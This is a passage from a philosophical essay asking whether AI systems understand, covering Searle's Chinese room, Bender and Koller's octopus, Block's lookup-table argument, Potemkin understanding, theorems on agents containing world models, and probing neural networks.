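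Searle could also have the man in the room do a neural network's calculations by hand. When critics proposed simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he replaced the neurons with water pipes and asked where the understanding was. But the man would work so slowly that the process is hard to imagine. A network that uses 100 billion adjustable numbers for each piece of a word needs roughly that many multiplications to produce it, so at one multiplication per second, the man would need more than 3,000 years for each piece. In a reply also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. The magnet would have to move vastly faster to produce visible light. Intuitions about a man calculating by hand may be just as misleading about a network.

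Another reply gives the computer a robot body with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link to the world, and that other kinds might still work.

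### Connection to the world

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to argue that language models lack such a link. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each islander will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply plausibly with praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus cannot work out an answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

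Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning. Their argument applies to fewer systems than people sometimes suppose. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that they define a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". Many current systems also learn from pictures and from people's judgements of their answers.

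The bear example has also become a poor test. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they are trained on far more text about bears than the islanders' messages contained. Bender and Koller could reply that such a model passes on advice without grasping what it means, but their conclusion would then rest on their account of meaning, and the octopus story would no longer support it.

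Chen and colleagues report a more direct answer. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who did meet him. Language models learn from texts written by people in such chains, so the word "Napoleon" in their output may also refer to Napoleon. Likewise, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, since it picked up the word from someone who was looking at one. Critics reply that a proper connection between words and things requires sensing and moving, or an intention to communicate, which they say language models lack.

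The chain through the writers may well determine what a system's words are about. But it isn't enough for understanding, because a photocopy of a biography of Napoleon is linked to him by the same chain and understands nothing. Chen and colleagues give another case, in which an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. A different Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same state. One may want to say that it understands only the first Alex. If so, its history determines whom its model is about, but the model would be equally good for either woman.

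The weather simulator is well grounded. Thermometers, balloons and satellites supply its starting values, so its numbers are connected to the air more directly and reliably than any words in a text. LOOK-UP is just as well connected to falling objects if its entries are real measurements. Grounding may still be necessary for understanding the outside world, but a lack of it cannot explain why we hesitate to say that the simulator understands weather.

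### Behaviour that follows from what the states mean

A system's states can carry information about something without that information explaining how the system works. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) bases her Functioning Criterion on this difference. Under the criterion, a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states and the relations between those meanings causally explain how it functions. They must also typically drive how its states develop and how it behaves outwardly. She allows that there may be other necessary conditions.

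Word2Vec, a program from 2013, shows what can go wrong. It learns from text to represent each word as a list of numbers, by predicting which words will appear near which others. One can then ask it what stands to Cambodia as "Swiss" stands to Switzerland by finding the word x that comes closest to satisfying

Switzerland − Swiss = Cambodia − x

The best match is supposed to be "Cambodian". One version of the program correctly answered 55% of such questions about meanings, such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?". So its numbers carry information about nations and families. But Titus says the positions of words in text are enough to explain the answers. Since people use words meaningfully, those positions correlate with meanings, and a program that tracks only the positions will often look as if it tracks the meanings. She calls this explanation the Statistical Hypothesis and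 prefers it wherever it is sufficient, because it is simpler.

Statistics about which words occur together can even explain mistakes that look human. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They tended to judge it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Word2Vec makes the same mistake, and one psychologist suggested that a similar process might lie behind the human judgements. Titus replies that Word2Vec makes the mistake because descriptions like Linda's occur near the word "feminist" more often than near "bank teller". On one common account, people consider what someone like Linda is typically like, which requires some idea of what a feminist is, beyond where the word occurs.

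To satisfy Titus, researchers could change a network's states and watch its behaviour, as one could with the counter's stored number. She considers this promising, but requires that the explanation in terms of meanings do better than one in terms of word statistics, and that the network have acquired the states through its general training. The one study she examined in detail did not meet the second requirement, because the researchers had trained their version of BERT on hand-labelled sentences so that it would detect the structure they then looked for.

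Later experiments meet these demands, at least in some cases. Nobody had taught the Othello network the board, yet altering its stored board changes the moves it makes even when the moves it has read stay the same. The statistics of those moves alone do not predict this. A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis can say that the altered state is only a summary of statistics, but she then has to specify before the experiment which statistics it summarizes and what they predict. Otherwise her hypothesis could explain any result. The experiments show that particular internal states have particular effects on a network's output, but not that a language model produces most of what it says in this way.

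Titus's appeal to simplicity is also weaker now. In 2023 she could plausibly say that a system such as GPT-3 summarised texts by picking up on phrases like "I will argue that", and that its summaries of obscure papers were poor. But nobody has described word statistics that would account for the 3-SAT proof. The Statistical Hypothesis is therefore no longer the obvious default, although the proof doesn't show what happened inside the model.

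The weather simulator arguably meets the Functioning Criterion, because we can explain why the simulated wind picked up over Denmark by pointing to the lower pressure to the east. This explanation can stand even if only the numbers and equations drive the simulator, since Titus accepts that formal properties ultimately drive a system, provided the changes in its states respect what those states mean. The simulator's equations meet that condition. Her criterion is only a necessary condition, so the simulator does not refute it, but whatever the simulator lacks must be something the criterion does not require.

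### Experience

Many people would object that the simulator has never felt rain. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen observes that when someone says "It's raining", we assume the speaker knows about weather and has felt rain on her skin. Searle later connected understanding with consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevan Harnad thinks that even a robot with well-grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

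This view is plausible for some subjects. Chen and colleagues quote Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can know the word and still lack the understanding her mother means. They also mention that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Someone may know the figure for years, then see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, representing the Sun and the Earth, and feel that she understands it for the first time. Some philosophers think this kind of understanding may require the conscious experience of imagining.

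The usual reply is that the feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to understanding. Many people feel sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. This is a good reason not to equate understanding with that feeling, but it doesn't answer the mother's point, which was about love and not about feeling that one understands love. Chen and colleagues suggest a way to accommodate her point, which is that experience may be a cause of understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can build a good model of love without having felt it, but once someone has the model, their understanding consists in the model.

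Requiring consciousness for understanding also makes understanding hard to detect. Philosophers discuss "zombies", imaginary beings that talk and behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If understanding English requires experience, zombies do not understand it, and nobody could tell them from people who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection could not have favored one over the other, since predators and mates would have treated both alike. It also describes a case in which someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, but has the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. Anyone who thinks she understood the question she heard must be judging by something other than her experience.

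Whether understanding requires experience probably depends on what is being understood. Someone from the tropics who has never felt snow can understand how it forms, though perhaps not what it is like to be out in a blizzard. People can also understand wind, though hardly anyone feels the small changes in air pressure that drive it. If an engineer could somehow make the simulator feel cold whenever the simulated temperature dropped, it would seem no closer to understanding why a cold front brings rain. Lack of experience may be one difference between the simulator and a meteorologist, but it does not seem to be the one that matters for meteorology. Experience would also be an impractical criterion because, as Chen and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted way to measure it.

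### Knowing why

A meteorologist can explain that it rained on Tuesday because cold air pushed under warm, moist air and lifted it until the moisture condensed, while a weather simulator can only calculate Tuesday's weather again. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi develop this difference in *Beyond World Models*. They take a world model to be a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and they give three cases in which someone could have such a model and still miss what there is to understand.

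Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer that tests whether a number is prime, made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall so that signals can run through the network repeatedly. To test 641, someone lays 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The signal runs through loops that test possible divisors. If one of them divides the number, the dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall. Otherwise, the dominoes in a "prime stretch" fall.

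With 641, a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. Someone who tracks every domino can say that its neighbour never fell, and neither did the neighbour's neighbour, which is true but unhelpful. A better explanation is that 641 is prime. Every composite number has a prime divisor no greater than its square root, which for 641 is about 25.3, and none of the nine primes up to 23 divides 641. This would explain the result just as well if a machine built from water pipes did the same calculation.

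The physical detail is still useful. If a misplaced domino keeps the prime stretch standing, the fact that 641 is prime will not explain why, and finding the fault requires a model of the dominoes. The example therefore shows that a model at one level can leave out the explanation that matters at another, but not that people understand the machine without a model.

The second case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who distinguished between checking a proof and understanding it. Most people, he wrote, want to know of the steps "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". A good illustration is Don Zagier's proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Take 13, and look for positive whole numbers with

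x² + 4yz = 13

The three solutions (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two. Since the number of solutions is odd, one must be left without a partner, and it must have y = z. This is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 2².

For this to work with every such prime, the number of solutions must always be odd. Zagier proves this by pairing the solutions off in another way, using three formulas, one of which turns (x, y, z) into (x + 2z, z, y − x − z). Checking the formulas is routine, but it is far from obvious why anyone would think of them. Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it. Someone who understood it could identify the key step, explain why it was a natural one to try, and outline the strategy without the details.

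Some programs check proofs without understanding them. The program that confirmed the 3-SAT proof verified every step, but nobody credits it with seeing why the algorithm works. A model that someone can change and run again, however, captures part of what Poincaré wanted. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adding 1. With 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31, which none of them divides, so the list was incomplete. Changing the last step helps show why he added 1. Adding 2 gives 32, which is divisible by 2, so the argument fails. Subtracting 1 gives 29, which none of the three divides, so the argument still works. Someone who can work out the effects of such changes understands more of the proof than someone who has only checked each line.

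The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and jump between them. Someone can picture this clearly and still wonder why anyone would believe it. Heated hydrogen gives off light in a few separate colours, while the physics of the time predicted a continuous range. Bohr's jumps explain the separate colours, because each jump releases a fixed amount of energy. An electron that falls from the third orbit to the second gives up about 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. The philosopher Karl Popper held that someone who does not know what problem the theory was meant to solve does not understand it as a solution.

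This seems right about understanding the theory but less so about understanding the atom. A student might understand hydrogen quite well, as far as Bohr's model goes, without knowing what troubled physicists in 1913. To understand why Bohr proposed the theory, she needs to know his goal and the obstacle he faced. Psychologists include goals among the five dimensions of a situation model, as in the story of Peter and the professor, but Gupta and Pruthi's definition of a world model leaves them out. The case therefore counts more against their narrow notion of a model than against the situation model used in reading research.

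### Whether the criterion fits anything

In all three cases, one can reply that the model could include the missing piece as a state. A model of the dominoes, for example, could have "the input is prime" as a state alongside the dominoes' positions. Gupta and Pruthi foresee this reply and answer that it would make the criterion empty. If states can stand for mathematical properties, strategies and motives, then whenever a model fails to capture some piece of understanding, defenders of the criterion can add a state that captures it. No case could then count against the claim that a model is enough for understanding, because the claim would allow the understanding itself to be put into the model.

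One reviewer of *Beyond World Models* found this argument itself circular, because Gupta and Pruthi define models too narrowly to contain the explanation and then find the explanation missing. The reviewer asked why allowing a concept of primality should make the approach impossible to refute. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they had kept to the level of abstraction usual in earlier research, because a theory whose level of abstraction can shift without limit is too vague to test. Another reviewer pointed out that they decline to define understanding, which leaves their own claim open to the same complaint of vagueness.

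Their answer is a fair objection to anyone who adds states after seeing the results, but it fails if investigators have to specify the states before the test. Suppose they claim that a network trained on the domino machine represents whether the input is prime, and they say in advance where in its activity this state is and which simple translation reads it. A rival suggestion is that the network only checks whether a number above 5 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Both methods give the right answer for 641. From 7 to 100, they disagree only about 49, 77 and 91, which are not prime but have none of these divisors. If the state translates to "prime" for 49, the investigators' claim is false.

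Investigators can also predict that switching the state from "prime" to "not prime" will make the network predict that the divisor stretch falls, and that the network will use the same state for a machine made of water pipes. An AI-written review of *Beyond World Models*, commissioned by the conference, proposes conditions of this kind, including correct predictions about interventions and transfer between different physical versions. These predictions could fail in many ways, so the claim is not compatible with every possible result. The investigators must also accept a failure, since someone who proposes a new state after every bad result will eventually find one that fits.

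But part of the objection still holds. Fixing the states in advance lets us test whether a system has a particular model, but not determine which states it needs in order to understand the domino machine. We put primality on the list because we already knew from mathematics, not from the criterion, that it explains what the dominoes do. Having the state is also not enough. A "prime" label next to 641 in a table would be one more entry for LOOK-UP. The system must also use the state to answer why the domino stays up, and to see that the answer would be different for 642.

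The weather simulator would fail such a test. It has no state that represents a cold front, although a meteorologist can find fronts in its numbers. Engineers could add a component that detects fronts and uses them to explain the rain and work out what would have happened without them. Some people would then say that the simulator understood a little about weather, but Searle would disagree because, on his view, the new component would only be manipulating more symbols.

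## Whether behaviour can show that a system has a model

Investigators have to look inside a network to find a "prime" state, or inside a weather simulator to establish that it has no state for a cold front. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot look inside it, and people rarely examine each other's brains, so they rely on what the chatbot or the other person says and does. Such behaviour is good evidence of a model only if a system without one would eventually behave differently.

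### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour might never show that a system has a model. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first strengthens the view he wants to refute, which defines intelligence by behaviour. Intelligence cannot simply be passing Turing's test, because a simple program may fool a gullible judge, and an intelligent person may fail because they are paralysed or playing dumb. Block therefore considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed person still has this capacity. It also seems impossible to fake, because anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent.

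Block's imaginary machine fakes understanding by looking up its replies. A typist can produce only a finite number of different texts in an hour, and some of these are conversations in which one party makes sense throughout. Suppose a huge team of programmers writes out all of these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence of one of them. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the rest of the hour. The machine has a sensible reply to everything the judge could type, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

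Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but nobody who learned his method would call him a brilliant player. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. In his view, Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could still be intelligent, as long as they did not simply look up their replies.

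The argument applies equally to situation models. If the judge mentions three turtles on a floating log and a fish swimming beneath them, the machine looks for conversations with the same words in the same places. It represents neither turtles nor a log, but it will answer correctly when the judge asks what the fish swam beneath.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker. It cannot discuss this morning's news, for example, but Block replies that neither could an intelligent castaway. It also falls silent when its recordings run out. Block points out that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years.

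### How large the table would be

Block makes a rough estimate himself. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes 100 of them. That gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine could save space by storing a single reply to each remark. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

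McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly using the 10,000 most common words. He counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn, so 50 turns give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which does not match his own figures, but his argument holds with either number.) The observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle. Even with one entry in every cubic Planck length, the universe could not hold the replies to the judge's first remark.

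Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and asks how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits per second. A conversation of t seconds can then go in about 2^(16.7t) ways, so a machine that can store C bits lasts for at most

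t = log₂ C / 16.7

seconds. If the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in every cubic Planck length, C would be about 10¹⁸⁴ and t about 37 seconds. Signals take time to cross such a machine, which reduces the figure to 27 seconds. In a universe ten times as old, and correspondingly larger, the machine would gain less than a second, because every extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic density of storage would last less than six seconds.

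### What the impossibility of the table proves

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. A logically possible exception, even a physically impossible one, refutes the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. His opponents could add that the system must not need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this condition is about how the system works inside, so adding it concedes psychologism.

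That reply succeeds against a constitutive criterion. It is much weaker against an evidential one, because no actual machine could contain a table larger than the universe. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point but argues that passing the test can still be a statistical proof, given weak assumptions about what can physically exist. In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes convinced by asking questions that the other party cannot foresee. Suppose a machine had stored sensible replies for nine in ten of the conversations a judge might start. It would pass 50 independent tests only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. A machine of feasible size could store only a vanishingly small share of hour-long conversations, so one that keeps passing must produce its replies in some more compact way.

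How a compact program would pass the test remains open. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the reply that we could explain such a program's success only by supposing that it has representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. He finds this extremely interesting, because whether a program had a mind would then depend on how fast its size grew with the length of the test, but he is reluctant to take a position. His caution seems right, at least about models. A large collection of heuristics is far more compact than Block's lookup table and need not contain a single consistent model of anything, so the size argument rules out the table but not every form of mimicry.

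McDermott challenges the comparison with a toaster. A program that runs for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure, rather than a team of writers, could in principle convert an intelligent program into a table. McDermott sees no reason to deny the converted version whatever mental states the original program had.

The counter on the line is a small example. Running the stored number and its update rule on every starting position and every sequence of up to ten moves would produce the table of 10,230 entries, so every entry comes from a model. But changing the stored number changes all the system's later answers, while changing one entry in the table affects only one answer. The table does not include the stored number on which all the answers depended. It contains the results of using a model, but McDermott's argument does not show that the table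 itself uses one.

### Tests that a small table can pass

Shieber's reply depends on the judge being free to ask almost anything. Block's table is enormous because so many conversations are possible. A published benchmark may have only a thousand questions, and a table of a thousand answers fits on a few pages. If the questions and answers are on a website, they may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may memorise them without anyone intending it.

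Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to half of the test. It will score

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

and the score alone will not reveal how much of this is memory. New questions of the same difficulty would, because the model would get only 60% of them right.

Even if the questions stay secret, scores can mislead when developers use them to choose between models. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, a principle known as Goodhart's law. If a developer tests 100 versions of a model on 100 yes-or-no questions and every version is guessing, each will get about 50 right, give or take 5, but the best will typically get 62 or 63. That score looks like modest ability, but on a fresh set of questions the same version will drop back to about 50.

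Training a model directly on a score is a far more powerful form of selection. It rewards whatever raises the score, including reliance on giveaway words like those that helped BERT choose between statements. Testers can guard against both contamination and selection by asking questions that nobody has used to train or choose the model, as with the unpublished problems in theoretical physics.

### Potemkin understanding

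Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that even new questions may be poor evidence if they were written to test people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions probably understands it. A language model might answer the same questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

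Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to recognise examples of the concept, produce one, or edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the word did not rhyme.

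After giving a correct definition, the models had average failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The researchers doubled the error rate for recognition so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would count as 1. The models therefore got about 27% of the recognition questions wrong, which is poor after a correct definition but well under half.

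People can also recite definitions they cannot apply, as Hills's driver does with the explanation of the icy road. Showing that the models' misunderstandings are unlike human ones would require comparing the models with people who had given equally good definitions. The models are also old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Despite these objections, the result still shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. The researchers established this by observing more behaviour, without looking inside any of the models, so their result supports asking a wider range of questions. It gives no reason to think that behaviour can never be enough.

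### Working out a model from an agent's choices

Block's table shows that good conversation does not guarantee a model, but some other kind of behaviour might. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but it proves less than the title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count the list of responses as the model. But the agent could respond to every state in the same way, so a heater that is permanently off could count as a model of a room that never needs heating.

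Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals, and this theorem casts doubt on Brooks's hope of doing without models. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal may consist of several sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, such as reaching position 5 on the line and then returning to 1. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal may also offer alternatives, either of which is enough.

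The agent's failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that an investigator can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

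|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The investigator does this by offering the agent bets framed as either-or goals. Suppose again that one move in ten fails, so that a move right from position 3 takes the counter to 4 with probability 0.9. The agent has to try this move 50 times, returning to 3 whenever it has left. Its opening move, made before these tries, commits it to a prediction. If it opens with a move left, it achieves the goal only if more than k of the 50 tries succeed, and if it opens with a move right, only if at most k succeed.

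When k is 10, a competent agent opens with left, since it will almost certainly have more than ten successes. When k is 49, it opens with right. The investigator raises k one step at a time and notes where the agent switches. The probability of at most 44 successes is 38%, and the probability of at most 45 is 57%, so the best agent switches when k reaches 45. Dividing 45 by 50 gives 0.9, the correct probability.

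An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet, but only when the two are nearly equal. With δ = 0.1, the bet it chooses must have at least a 47% chance of success. The worse bet has a 38% chance when k is 44 and a 43% chance when k is 45, so this agent must also switch at 45. Each try counts as two sub-goals, one for making the move from 3 and one for the result, so 50 tries plus the opening move make a goal of depth 101.

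The estimate in this example is exact, but the theorem guarantees only that the error is below the bound. For δ = 0.1, the bound is as follows.

| Depth n | Tries | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The bound is largest when P is 0.5, and cutting it to about a third takes ten times the depth. At depth 11 it guarantees little, since it allows an estimate of 0.74 when the true probability is 0.5. The last column shows that at depth 101, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. An agent can therefore meet the standard while knowing nothing about some rare events, even ones that matter a great deal to the people around it.

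Deeper goals can also make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it does so on goals of depth 901, the bound is as tight as for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. Succeeding even occasionally at very long tasks requires accurate knowledge of how the environment works.

Few real agents are reliable on every goal, and complete failure on a single goal makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version of the method on agents that failed completely at some goals. The agents learned from records of random behaviour in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method does not need agents to be reliable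 on every goal, although the test world was very small.

### Immediate goals, chance and hidden states

The depth requirement is essential, as a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows. It covers agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, an investigator can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. For example, an agent at position 3 that has to reach 4 on the next move should move right whether that works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as moving left is worse. An agent can therefore act perfectly one step at a time without any estimate of how likely each outcome is.

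The main theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption, but only for agents with δ below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and nothing could be learned from its choices. The new bound is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101, instead of 0.07, and about 0.59 at depth 11, which is too large to be useful.

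Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. An investigator can ask the agent to choose between one failure on the next try and a run of r successes. If P is 0.9, the failure has a probability of 0.1, a run of 21 successes about 0.109 (0.9²¹), and a run of 22 about 0.098. The best agent therefore switches from the run to the failure when r rises from 21 to 22, and from this switch the investigator can conclude that P lies between about 0.897 and 0.901. So the agent does not have to be good at every complicated goal for its choices to reveal what it knows.

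Surprisingly, the theorem holds even for agents that cannot fully observe their environment, including an agent to which all states look the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals do not require the agent to find its way. Since there is no time limit, it can wander at random until it has made the required move often enough, and it needs knowledge only for the opening bet. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could do perfectly well without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension is therefore correct, but it shows less than one might hope about how agents find their way in a world they can only partly see.

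### What the recovered model amounts to

In the title of the paper by Richens and colleagues, "contain" means that the transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices, to within the bound. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents, this theorem holds regardless of the agent's internal workings, so a look-up table of the right move for every goal and history would also "contain" a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

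The probabilities that the investigator's method recovers must come from the agent. The same method works for every agent and environment that the theorem covers, without being given those probabilities, and it would return different values from an agent suited to a different world. It therefore differs from an overcomplicated translation that works out a board position itself from a bare list of moves. The form in which the agent holds the information remains unknown.

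Size is an argument against tables here too. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that even the five-position line has roughly 2^(2^110) at depth 11, a number with more than 10³² digits. But the method uses only the agent's opening moves in a few kinds of bet. For the line at depth 101, there are 2,040 such bets (5 positions × 2 moves × 4 possible new positions × 51 values of k). A cheat who knew them in advance could fit the answers into a small table, just as a model can memorise a benchmark. To rule this out, the investigator has to choose goals that nobody could have foreseen and let the agent carry them out.

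The recovered function also leaves open what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. It gives the probability of each result of an action, which makes it useful for planning. But suppose the agent tries to move the counter right from 3 and the move fails. If moves fail because the whole mechanism jams on one turn in ten, a move left would have failed too. If left and right moves use separate motors that fail independently, a move left would probably have worked. The transition function is the same in both cases, with a 90% chance of success in either direction.

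It also does not always reveal what causes what within a single moment. An agent in the building with the air duct could achieve all its goals without knowing whether the flap controls the fan or the fan moves the flap, as long as none of its own actions sets either one separately. It would need to know once someone else started propping the flap open. The 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt is about adapting to such changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that this requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

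The result is still a clear improvement on a conversation test for judging from behaviour whether a system has a model. It specifies which behaviour to look for, how much that behaviour reveals, and how large the remaining error can be. When the goals are too varied and a table of answers would be too large for anyone to have prepared it, the likely explanation is that the system has an inner model in the fuller sense, with parts that correspond to the situation and guide what the system does. This remains an inference, and other behavioural tests, such as retraining the system on a new task, may support or undermine it.

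Failure to recover a model is harder to interpret. A system may represent its surroundings accurately but plan so badly that it misses most of its goals. The method may then recover little or nothing from the system's choices, even though an investigator who examined its internal activity might find the model.

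## Whether looking inside a network can show that it has a model

Researchers can record every number in an artificial network at every step of its calculation, which nobody can do with a brain. If a system's behaviour doesn't show in what form it holds its information, researchers might be able to find out from these numbers. This is difficult because there are a great many of them and none is labelled.

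### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually read a network's activity with a probe, a small predictor that they train separately. They run the network on many inputs, record its activity on each, and label each record with the property they are looking for, such as what stands on one square of a board. The probe learns to predict the label from the activity, and the researchers test it on new inputs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can combine the activity in more complicated ways.

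In the example of the counter on the line, the translation from the stored number to the position is a linear probe. If the line had no walls, the position would be the starting position plus the number of moves right, minus the number of moves left. This is a weighted sum of the moves, so a linear probe would work just as well on a system that had only recorded them. With walls, it would not work as well, because the position is no longer a weighted sum of the moves. From position 5, where a wall blocks moves right, right then left leads to 4, left then right to 5, right twice to 5, and left twice to 3. If a weighted sum gave the position, the first two results would have the same total as the last two, but 4 + 5 is 9 and 5 + 3 is 8. A probe's success is therefore little evidence of a model unless the same kind of probe would have failed on the raw input.

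Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in an easily readable form. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite evidence that probes can pick up information that a network carries along from its input and never uses. Researchers can test for use in the same way as with the counter's stored number, by changing the internal state, leaving the input alone, and checking whether the output changes to match.

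### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's colour may depend on many earlier moves.

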